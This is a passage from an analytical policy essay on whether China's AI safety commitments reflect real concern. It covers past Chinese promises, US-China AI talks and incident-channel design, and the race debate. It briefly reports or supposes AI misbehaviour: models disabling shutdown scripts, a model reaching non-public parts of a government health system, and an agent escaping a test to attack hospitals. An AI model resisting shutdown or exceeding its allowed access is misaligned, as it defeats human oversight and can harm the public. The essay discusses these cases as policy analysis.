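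The best evidence of the export motive is still the remark about winning trust abroad in the official commentary on version 2.0 of TC260's safety framework. Colville is right to take the remark seriously, since it appeared alongside a domestic policy document. But an official who sincerely wanted stricter safety rules might have written the same sentence to persuade colleagues who cared mostly about growth.

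The China Daily article discussed what China might gain even more openly. It argued that a global body would set standards, certification schemes and safety frameworks that American companies would have to follow, possibly as a condition of entering the market. The article was an opinion piece rather than a policy, but an editor at a state newspaper evidently considered it acceptable to print.

A lot of money is also at stake. Graylin found that Chinese AI companies earn little at home from general assistants and other text services, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Chatham House argues that exports and diplomacy reinforce each other. Good models give other countries a reason to listen to China about rules, and the worldwide use of those models, including nearly a billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family, strengthens China's case for helping to write them. A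 Chinese official said privately that Beijing plans to greatly expand WAICO's membership, mostly in the Global South.

This case has weaknesses too. The essay and the newsletter are both Colville's work, so they are not independent of each other. An export motive also doesn't explain everything Beijing does. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, and Chatham House warned that such limits would make Chinese AI less popular. A government that cared only about sales would be unlikely to consider them, though Beijing may be doing so to protect a technological lead rather than for safety.

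China has not necessarily gained much influence either. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, another ASPI publication, called the 29 signatures an impressive achievement but noted that Chinese efforts to shape governance in other fields have not always succeeded. *From innovation to deployment*, an article in Internet Policy Review, found that China's promises of inclusion centred on states and lacked "operational substance".

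### Can China want both safety and influence?

Colville's evidence that China wants status and customers is convincing, but it is only weak evidence against the view that China is also worried about AI. A country that makes airliners might seek an international safety certificate both to prevent crashes and to sell more planes, and its interest in sales wouldn't show that it doesn't care about crashes.

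Safety talk may not be a good way to win over WAICO's members. Before the UN dialogue in Geneva, governments and other groups sent in more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin reports that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments put capacity building (training, equipment and expertise) first. If Beijing wanted only the support of developing countries, it could have promised them training and computing power and left out the passages on emergency response and interpretability. Some officials may have believed in those passages, or Beijing may have wanted to reassure foreign customers and scientists, or simply to sound like everyone else at the UN.

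The two motives conflict when safety would reduce China's sales or influence. In aviation, this happens when a regulator grounds planes made in its own country. The equivalent for AI would be WAICO warning its members about a Chinese model that their companies were already using.

Something like this is conceivable. At WAIC in 2026, several people told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. These were private conversations, not offers from the Chinese government. In August, Graylin suggested watching over the next 90 days for WAICO's first substantive work programme. On 9 November, Guo was still promising to get the organisation running. He said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity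 building for the Global South, and Xinhua's report of his remarks doesn't mention safety.

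## Does China keep agreements of this kind when relations worsen?

China's AI commitments are too recent to have been through a serious crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan, but some older Chinese promises have been through several. The most similar ones are political statements with no built-in penalty for breaking them, often about activities that outsiders can only partly see. They suggest that Beijing readily breaks off talks when it is angry with Washington and usually resumes them later. China has kept its promises about conduct for as long as it had its own reasons to do so.

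### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Xi and Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets to benefit its own companies. The deal still allowed ordinary spying on governments and armies. It came with a hotline and regular talks between ministers, much like the 2026 arrangement for AI. Xi had a strong incentive to agree, because the Obama administration was openly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets.

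In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests were breaking into about 90 percent fewer networks than two years earlier. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye gave several possible reasons, including Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American pressure, such as the criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so some of the fall may reflect hackers becoming more careful.

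The hacking never stopped completely. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the announcement. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with crimes that included stealing satellite navigation designs from the company Trimble between December 2015 and March 2016. That indictment didn't accuse the Chinese government, but later ones did. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to hack more than 45 technology companies. The United States and Britain both said that China had broken its word, which China denied.

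Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, gave probably the fairest summary in November 2018, when he said that the hacking had dropped dramatically after the agreement but that China was by then well outside its terms. The two countries were in a trade war by 2018, so the pledge does seem to have weakened along with the relationship. But if the Trimble charges are right, some of the theft happened while relations were still fairly good. The ministers held their last dialogue in October 2017, in a form that the Trump administration had revised.

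The pledge was not legally binding, yet it may have helped to change what China did for a year or two, which is encouraging for AI. But it was backed by a threat of sanctions, and private companies were counting the break-ins. China's AI promises have no comparable threat or monitoring behind them.

### The Spratly Islands

At the same White House press conference, Xi said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea where China had been building artificial islands. By the end of 2016, satellite images published by the think tank CSIS showed what appeared to be anti-aircraft guns on all seven of China's outposts there. In May 2018 CNBC reported, citing American intelligence, that China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of them. The commander of American forces in the Pacific said in 2022 that China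 had fully militarized at least three islands.

Chinese officials dispute that this broke a promise. They say a country may put defensive equipment on its own territory, and that the United States was militarising the area by sending warships. The first American patrol near the new islands came about a month after Xi spoke. Xi had also described a current intention rather than promised never to deploy weapons.

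This defence is weak, because anti-ship missiles and runways for fighter jets are hard to describe as anything but militarisation. A 3,000-metre runway on one reef was already close to completion when Xi spoke, so either he was using the word in a very narrow sense or he didn't mean it. The vagueness still helped him, because it let Beijing deny a breach that was visible in satellite images. Xi's calls to keep AI "under human control" leave at least as much room for denial, and a breach inside an AI model would not be visible that way.

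The penalty was also small. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise, and China kept its missiles where they were.

### The nuclear test moratorium

China conducted its last acknowledged nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium on testing the next day. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September but, like the United States, has never ratified it. The moratorium has lasted through the bombing of the Belgrade embassy, the 2001 spy plane collision and two trade wars.

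China's promise to stop nuclear testing is the best precedent for the hopeful view, because it put China at a disadvantage. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China stopped with far less data for designing new warheads. That made the American lead in knowledge harder to close, and Beijing would fear the same from a limit on AI today.

Washington disputes whether China has fully kept the promise. In 2020 the State Department raised concerns about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site, but did not claim to have proof of an explosion. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling its seismic waves. The international body that monitors the test ban replied that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test on that day. After American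 officials pointed to a station in Kazakhstan, the monitors said the station had recorded two events twelve seconds apart, both too small for them to determine the cause.

The public evidence is inconclusive. The accusers also had a motive to make the charge, since Trump had called in October 2025 for American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Even if DiNanno is right, China seems to have given up large explosions. Its breach would be real, but limited to one or more very small explosions, which are the hardest to detect.

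The moratorium had several advantages that a limit on AI would lack. All five of the original nuclear powers had stopped testing by 1996, and each knew that the others might start again if it did. A nuclear explosion is also easy to define, and a worldwide network can detect any sizeable one. A secret training run in a Chinese data centre would be much harder to detect.

### Suspended talks

China has been far less reliable about keeping talks going. On 5 August 2022, days after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled calls between military commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on drugs, crime, illegal migration and climate change. None of these had much to do with Taiwan, but Washington wanted the cooperation, and Beijing withheld it as punishment.

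In February 2023, while the military talks were suspended, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers the same day, and China refused. The refusal is an awkward precedent for an emergency line, which is meant to help in just this kind of sudden incident between suspicious governments. The military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023.

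In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had been held only once, in November 2023. Some cooperation on nuclear risk continued after the suspension. In September 2024 China notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, and two months later Xi agreed to the Lima statement. Beijing seems able to stop a formal dialogue in protest and still cooperate on the same subject when that suits it.

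The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) has the longest record of any of these channels. The American and Chinese defence ministries signed it in January 1998 so that naval and air officers would meet regularly to discuss how their ships and aircraft could operate safely near each other. It did not create an emergency line. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to get Chinese officials on the phone, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Five months after the collision, officers met under the MMCA to discuss it.

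The MMCA has had other failures. In December 2020 the Chinese side didn't attend a scheduled meeting, and each country blamed the other for a dispute about the agenda. After the 2022 cancellation, there was no meeting until April 2024. But officers met in Shanghai in April 2025, the week Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, and again in Hawaii that November. The agreement has lasted through every crisis since 1998, though it was of little use during some of them.

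### What a handful of cases can show

An observer might count the test moratorium as kept and the pledges on hacking and the Spratlys as broken. If the observer initially considered every rate of promise-keeping from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, then after seeing one promise in three kept, they should be 95 percent confident that the true rate is between about 7 and 81 percent. These three cases would therefore be hardly any help in estimating how often China keeps its word, even if they were a random sample of comparable promises.

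The best-known cases overrepresent broken promises. Analysts remember the Spratly statement because China so visibly went back on it, while promises it quietly keeps don't make the news. In December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would control all forms of fentanyl. China did so the following May, while the trade war was getting worse, and direct shipments to the United States almost stopped. Chinese companies then sold the ingredients, which the promise hadn't covered, to Mexican gangs. But China bought less than 60 percent of the American exports it had agreed to buy under a 2020 trade deal, partly because of the pandemic.

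Whether China is keeping its current promises is also in dispute. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* that in early November the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, urged Beijing to "fully implement its past commitments" on farm purchases and minerals. On the same call, China complained about American trade restrictions.

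The cases mainly show what made promises last. China kept its promises best when the other side was also bound, a breach was easy to define, and someone could detect it. It did worst on the Spratlys, where the promise was vague and the military gain from breaking it was large. The AI commitments look more like the Spratly statement than the test moratorium, although nobody can yet say that China has broken any of them.

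### US-China AI talks from 2024 to 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in California to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. Neither team came from an institution that could test advanced models or control their release. China didn't walk out of the talks, but the two sides never held a second round, and the channel lapsed when Trump succeeded Biden.

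The next attempt began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society found it telling that Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit while Washington issued no parallel statement. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* described a similar difference across the whole summit, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did talk about AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the discussions probably wouldn't be happening if China were ahead. He planned to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then spread them to the world.

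In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that US and Chinese officials would hold AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington. They met on the weekend of 19 September, and Bessent focused on an incident channel. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The rest of the round covered tariffs, trade and investment.

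Putting AI in the trade talks has advantages, since Bessent is close to Trump and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, is far more senior than the diplomats in Geneva. But it also ties AI safety to a dispute that regularly escalates. The current trade truce expires in January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could easily end too. The arrangement also gives Beijing a convenient place to ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety.

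Just before he met Xi, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). If he was right about China, Xi's public calls for joint rules didn't match what his officials were saying in private. But Trump had an obvious reason to claim that Xi agreed with him, and no Chinese statement confirms the claim. Two days after Trump's remark, the governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel anyway.

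Their accounts of each step are compatible, mostly because the Chinese ones contain so little detail.

| Step | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Bessent spoke of guardrails; no official statement on a dialogue | Announced an AI dialogue |
| First dialogue, September 2026 | Bessent worked on an incident channel | An AI dialogue within the trade talks |
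| Washington summit, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, incident channel | "AI Dialogue", incident channel |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Testing before release, human judgement, incident alerts | Shared risks and misunderstandings |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | Xi called for cooperation on safety and human control |

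In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the most detailed agenda so far. He expected the two sides to share "best practices" for checking advanced models before companies release them and for keeping people in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

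Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) covered the same speech but left out testing and incident alerts. It was a short report on a gala dinner, so the omission isn't a refusal. China's official summary of the September agreement did include the incident channel. But EconoTimes noted that the summary didn't list the other items on Bessent's agenda, checks before release and human authority over important decisions. For now, the United States says it expects to discuss testing before release with China, but China hasn't publicly promised to discuss it.

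### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China had cancelled talks in 2022 and 2024 in response to American moves on Taiwan. This time it went ahead with the meeting, and Xi again asked for cooperation on AI safety. That is mildly encouraging, but Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and cancelling his most important meeting would have embarrassed him. Beijing also cares less about chip controls than about Taiwan.

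Trump told NBC that he and Xi both had a strong interest in superintelligence and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that "we didn't get into the definition". Some headlines described this as an agreement on minimum guardrails, but by Trump's account both leaders thought some guardrails would be good and didn't agree on any particular one. On the same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and "won't allow that".

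The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi says the two countries "should" cooperate against AI risks, but not that they have agreed to do so. The report does mention one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, so Xinhua was willing to report agreements. The claim that China accepted minimum guardrails in Shenzhen therefore rests on one loose remark by Trump.

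It is also doubtful that the AI dialogue due in November took place. China had announced it for that month, and the White House had said it would happen "by November". On 17 November EconoTimes reported that neither government had given a date. A week later Gilad Abiri, in a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue as set for November and mentioned no meeting. By 5 December neither government had publicly reported one.

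Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. If the round was delayed, the delay is weak evidence of China's intentions, because either side could have caused it. One plausible explanation, from Asia Society, is that neither government has a body with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The main American testing centre can only make recommendations, and several US agencies are competing to lead. At least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies, including the army, have a stake in the subject. The round may have missed its month only because nobody had decided whom to send. The next obvious occasion for news is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

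### What the incident channel lacks

The incident channel is so far closer to an agreement to create a hotline than to a working one, though Berkowitz reports that some people have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The two governments haven't said publicly who would answer it.

If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test at a company in Hangzhou and started breaking into American hospitals, the company's engineers would understand the problem first, but they couldn't call Washington without permission. A diplomat could make the call but might not understand what the agent was doing. The Cyberspace Administration could probably order the company to shut down its servers, but that wouldn't stop copies already running elsewhere. Someone would have to bring these people together within hours, and in 2001 and 2023 the Chinese government couldn't or wouldn't arrange even a conversation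 that quickly.

There is also no public threshold for reporting. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. Without a public threshold, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing if the system had been Chinese. A low threshold would produce many minor reports and reveal the weaknesses of each country's laboratories to the other government, while a high one might delay the first warning until after the damage had occurred.

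In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one country might mistake a technical accident for an attack. An escaped Chinese AI agent that broke into an American power company would look much like a Chinese military hacker. A prompt call from China saying "this is ours, and we didn't intend it" could be extremely valuable if the Americans believed it. China would have the same problem believing an American call.

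Bessent described a way to notify the other side swiftly, but neither government has published a rule on what the recipient must do or whether the sender must hand over technical details. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to make every effort to render its own weapon harmless. An AI agreement could name a few triggers, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control, and require a reply within a set number of hours.

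In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to address these gaps, modeled on the MMCA. Its members would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials and companies. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both governments see some value in them.

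The MMCA's survival supports that argument, but its failures suggest a change to the design. Regular meetings help build habits and agree on terms, but China loses little by canceling them to punish the United States for something else. An emergency line should therefore be separate from the meetings, with a written promise to keep it open during political disputes. If China accepted such a promise, it would give up a form of punishment it has used repeatedly. That would be stronger evidence of its intentions than its agreement to the channel was.

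### What using the channel would reveal

| What might happen | What it would suggest about China |
|---|---|
| It reports a dangerous failure in a Chinese model that Washington hadn't noticed | It is worried enough to give up some secrecy and pride |
| It warns about an American model | Very little, since complaining costs nothing |
| It answers an American warning quickly and shares technical details | It takes the channel seriously |
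| It doesn't answer an American warning | It is unwilling, or nobody had the authority to reply |
| It suspends the channel over Taiwan | It still ranks AI safety below political disputes |
| It sends no messages | Almost nothing, unless a serious incident later comes to light |

The first case would be by far the most informative. A report would hurt a Chinese company's reputation and might help American officials who want tighter chip controls, so a government that used safety talk only for status would be very tempted to keep quiet. But even a report would show that the government was worried without showing that it was willing to slow down.

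Silence on the channel would be the hardest to interpret, because neither Washington nor Beijing would know how many incidents the other had decided not to report. Outsiders would know even less, since the governments may keep their messages secret, and might learn that the channel had been used only when somebody leaked it or wanted the credit.

### Are Xi's offers cheap because Trump will refuse them?

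Xi keeps calling for joint rules on AI while Trump continues to reject global regulation. Sceptics can therefore argue that Xi risks almost nothing by making these calls, because they make him look responsible and Trump reckless, and China never has to follow the rules.

The argument is sound in principle, and an example with invented numbers shows when it applies. Suppose offering joint limits gains China 5 points of goodwill, but a Chinese government that doesn't want the limits would lose 100 points if the United States accepted. With a 2 percent chance of acceptance, the expected loss is 2 points, so even an unwilling government makes the offer. With a 20 percent chance, the expected loss is 20 points, so an unwilling government doesn't make it. The same offer is therefore weak evidence of willingness when the partner will almost certainly refuse, and much better evidence when it might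 agree.

The calculation changes if the offer is vague, because a vague commitment is easier to abandon. If China would lose only 10 points by abandoning the agreed limits afterwards, an unwilling government would make the offer whenever the chance of acceptance was below 50 percent. Xi has asked for cooperation and human control but not for any particular limit, so he could easily back out. He would risk fairly little by making such offers, even with a more receptive president in the White House.

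Biden, who was more receptive than Trump, was president until January 2025, so China's behavior during his term allows a rough check. China was already calling for shared AI rules in 2023, so Xi didn't invent the position to embarrass Trump. But when the Biden administration backed more specific texts on frontier models and military AI in 2024, China declined to sign them. It then accepted the narrow Lima statement. At least China's preference for general language, then, doesn't depend on who is the US president.

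A reasonable reply to the sceptics is that agreeing to talks exposes China to requests. Xi could have limited himself to speeches, but his officials now have to meet Americans who may ask how Chinese companies test their models, or why they release the weights of models that are good at hacking. Washington could use each refusal against China. Bessent has already made part of his agenda public, so people may notice if China won't discuss testing before release.

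This reply has some force, but the talks carry little risk for China so far. Exchanging "best practices" doesn't require anyone to adopt them, and officials can refuse requests privately. American requests are also likely to stay modest while the Trump administration opposes strong rules for its own companies. In return for this small risk, China gets a regular chance to make its own requests about chips. Agreeing to the talks may have hurt its pride, given Bessent's remark about American values, but Asia Times found Chinese commentators giving a more flattering account, in which Washington had asked for talks out of fear. Even an unwilling China could therefore have agreed to the talks without much difficulty.

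Xi could make a more convincing offer, even to a president who was likely to refuse. He could promise, for example, that China would delay by six months the public release of any model above a stated level of hacking ability if American companies did the same. Abiri similarly suggests that the next round cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Even if Trump refused, the offer would remain open to his successor and American advocates of regulation would quote it for years, so proposing the limit would be risky for a government that didn't want it.

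## Do the commitments refute the claim that China is racing?

China's commitments don't refute the claim that it is racing, because a country could keep all of them and still race. But people who talk about a race are usually making three different claims at once, and the commitments matter more for some than for others.

| Claim | Commitments that bear on it | How much they tell us |
|---|---|---|
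| China wants to build AGI first in order to dominate | The 2025 Action Plan and WAICO, which are mostly about spreading AI | A little, because no commitment stops anyone from building AGI |
| China won't accept limits even if others do | The Bletchley Declaration, the Lima statement, the incident channel | The most, though none of them limits frontier models |
| The two countries compete hard in AI | None | Almost nothing |

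The claim that China would race whatever the United States did matters most for American policy. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, advocates of racing sometimes say that it would be worthwhile even if it provoked China, but more often say that China would race anyway, so diplomacy is pointless.

Nobody has properly tested the claim that China is racing, because no government has offered China binding limits that would apply equally to the United States. Beijing rejected Dario Amodei's slowdown proposal in September 2026, but Amodei didn't speak for the US government, and his plan would have kept China behind. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, report that his essay also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales so that the United States would keep its edge. Xinhua's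 *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk also called for slower development that weekend, but they didn't speak for the US government either.

The third claim is true, and safety promises have no bearing on it. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of "distilling" American models, or extracting their abilities to improve the companies' own models. The agencies said this had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026). China rejected the accusation. If the accusation is right, the companies are trying very hard to keep up. But it is weaker evidence for the first claim, because copying is a poor way to get far ahead.

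### The critics

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, is probably the best-known critic of the race narrative. In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. They also cited CnAISDA and the Action Plan as evidence that China was taking meaningful steps on safety. Their evidence about targets and spending is much better than their evidence about safety bodies, because a country racing in secret could easily set up a body like CnAISDA but would struggle to hide an effort the size of the Manhattan Project.

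Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds evidence of this kind. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI, but they have far less money to pursue it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

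Lu Chuanying of Tongji University describes the same difference from the Chinese side in a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Lu writes that the United States concentrates resources on better models, while China treats general-purpose AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy. Lu also says that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI, which is a little too strong. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", though that is much weaker than a plan to develop it first.

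This evidence could go out of date quickly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke relied partly on Chinese advisers doubting that AGI was near, and that was before TC260 wrote about AI systems that improve themselves at an accelerating pace. MIRI reads that passage as a sign of concern, and it probably is. But it also suggests that officials now take very powerful AI seriously, which removes one reason to think they wouldn't race to build it.

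The critics also argue that American companies promoted the race narrative because it was useful to them. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a Californian bill on safety testing on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, and in every proposal, in its AI policy suggestions to the Trump administration.

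Companies such as OpenAI want looser rules, which is a good reason to check what they say about China but doesn't show that they are wrong. Their fears may be sincere, just as China's safety concerns may be sincere even though it wants to sell its models.

The critics are also fewer than they seem. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the Wire China essay and the research paper behind much of Transformer's article. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a longer argument of its own, but it also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

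Other critics dispute that anyone could win. Lawfare published an argument that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so fast that racing ahead often helps competitors. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the most popular model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. If these critics are right, a race for dominance would be a waste of effort. But governments sometimes pursue things they can't get, so we can learn little from their argument about what China is trying to do.

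### The case for the narrative

Some defenders of the narrative put it simply. Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins". The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance" and the West does not. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, have made a more careful case. Both think that very powerful AI could give one country a decisive military and economic advantage. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognize the importance of AGI, and feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. He also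 argued for racing on safety grounds, because a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to make its AI safe, while a country that is only just ahead would risk being overtaken if it paused.

This argument requires only that China could start racing, even if it isn't now, that it could catch up, and that it would be dangerous if it got ahead. The critics' evidence about China's current plans therefore doesn't refute it. Neither do the safety commitments, because China made them before its leaders had any reason to think AGI was within their reach, and they don't show whether China would keep such promises once it was.

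Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan depends on several doubtful assumptions. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without China attacking first. It would then have to use its lead to work on safety, which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in the United States. These are strong objections to racing, but they don't make a Chinese lead less dangerous.

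Even Amodei, a leading advocate of staying ahead of China, doesn't seem to accept the second claim, that China will refuse all limits. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", which would be odd to propose if he thought cooperation was impossible, so he treats China's willingness to accept limits as an open question.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real danger to AI safety is allowing "any nation other than the United States" to decide the world's standards. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, says that Beijing wants to take part as an equal in setting those standards. The two governments could therefore both want some limits and still fail to agree, because neither will let the other write them.

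The best evidence about China's present conduct for the claim that it is racing probably comes from its army, which made none of the eight commitments. Lee found little evidence in public Chinese military doctrine of a constituency for restraint. But armies rarely publish doctrine that favours restraint, and wanting better drones and targeting doesn't imply a plan to build AGI.

### The same test for the United States

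The United States also signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Biden agreed to the Lima statement alongside Xi. If these commitments showed that China wasn't racing, they would show the same about the United States, and hardly anyone believes that. In January 2025, two months after Lima, Axios reported that Biden's senior officials had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", according to Transformer. That month, Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, "must lead the world on the development of AI", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Trump agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel in September 2026, but Lee reports that Trump said afterwards he still intended to outpace China.

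A government can therefore sign these texts in good faith and still compete as hard as it can. China's signatures don't rule out that it is doing this, but the comparison doesn't show that it is.

The comparison works only for commitments that both countries made, and Washington has nothing quite like WAICO or TC260's framework. Other evidence also shows that the United States is racing, such as its chip controls, its companies' enormous spending, and an official plan titled "Winning the Race". The equivalent evidence for China is thinner, which supports the critics. Even the American record is mixed, though. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to do.

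### What weak compliance doesn't prove

The poor safety record of Chinese companies does not show that China is cutting corners to win a race, either. They have published no safety frameworks, and Z.ai broke the promise to publish one that it made in Seoul under the name Zhipu. But the French company Mistral scored lower on the Future of Life Institute's index than any Chinese company, and nobody thinks France is racing to dominate the world.

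Companies neglect safety for many reasons. They may lack computing power or trained staff, or they may put their effort into following content rules, because breaking those could actually put them out of business. Some may do more safety work than they disclose. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks internally and doesn't publish the results.

Chinese officials may also be confident that they could stop a rogue AI. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could simply pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and detain the people responsible. A government with that confidence would take few precautions, even if it had no plan to dominate anyone. The confidence may be misplaced, since TC260 itself describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down.

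The lack of safety frameworks makes it somewhat less likely that China would accept strict limits, but it is much weaker evidence of whether China is trying to build AGI first. For anyone worried about loss of control, the motive may not matter much, because a careless laboratory is dangerous whether or not it is racing.

### Why both countries might race when neither wants to

International relations scholars call it a "security dilemma" when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Two countries can end up in an arms race this way even if neither wants one.

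An example with invented numbers shows how. These are the benefits to the United States of each outcome, and China's are the mirror image.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. But suppose the United States thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 2 on average (half of 4 plus half of 0), and racing is worth 2.5 (half of 3 plus half of 2), so the United States races. It will hold back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that China will too. China makes the same calculation, and when it sees the United States racing, it becomes less confident of American restraint.

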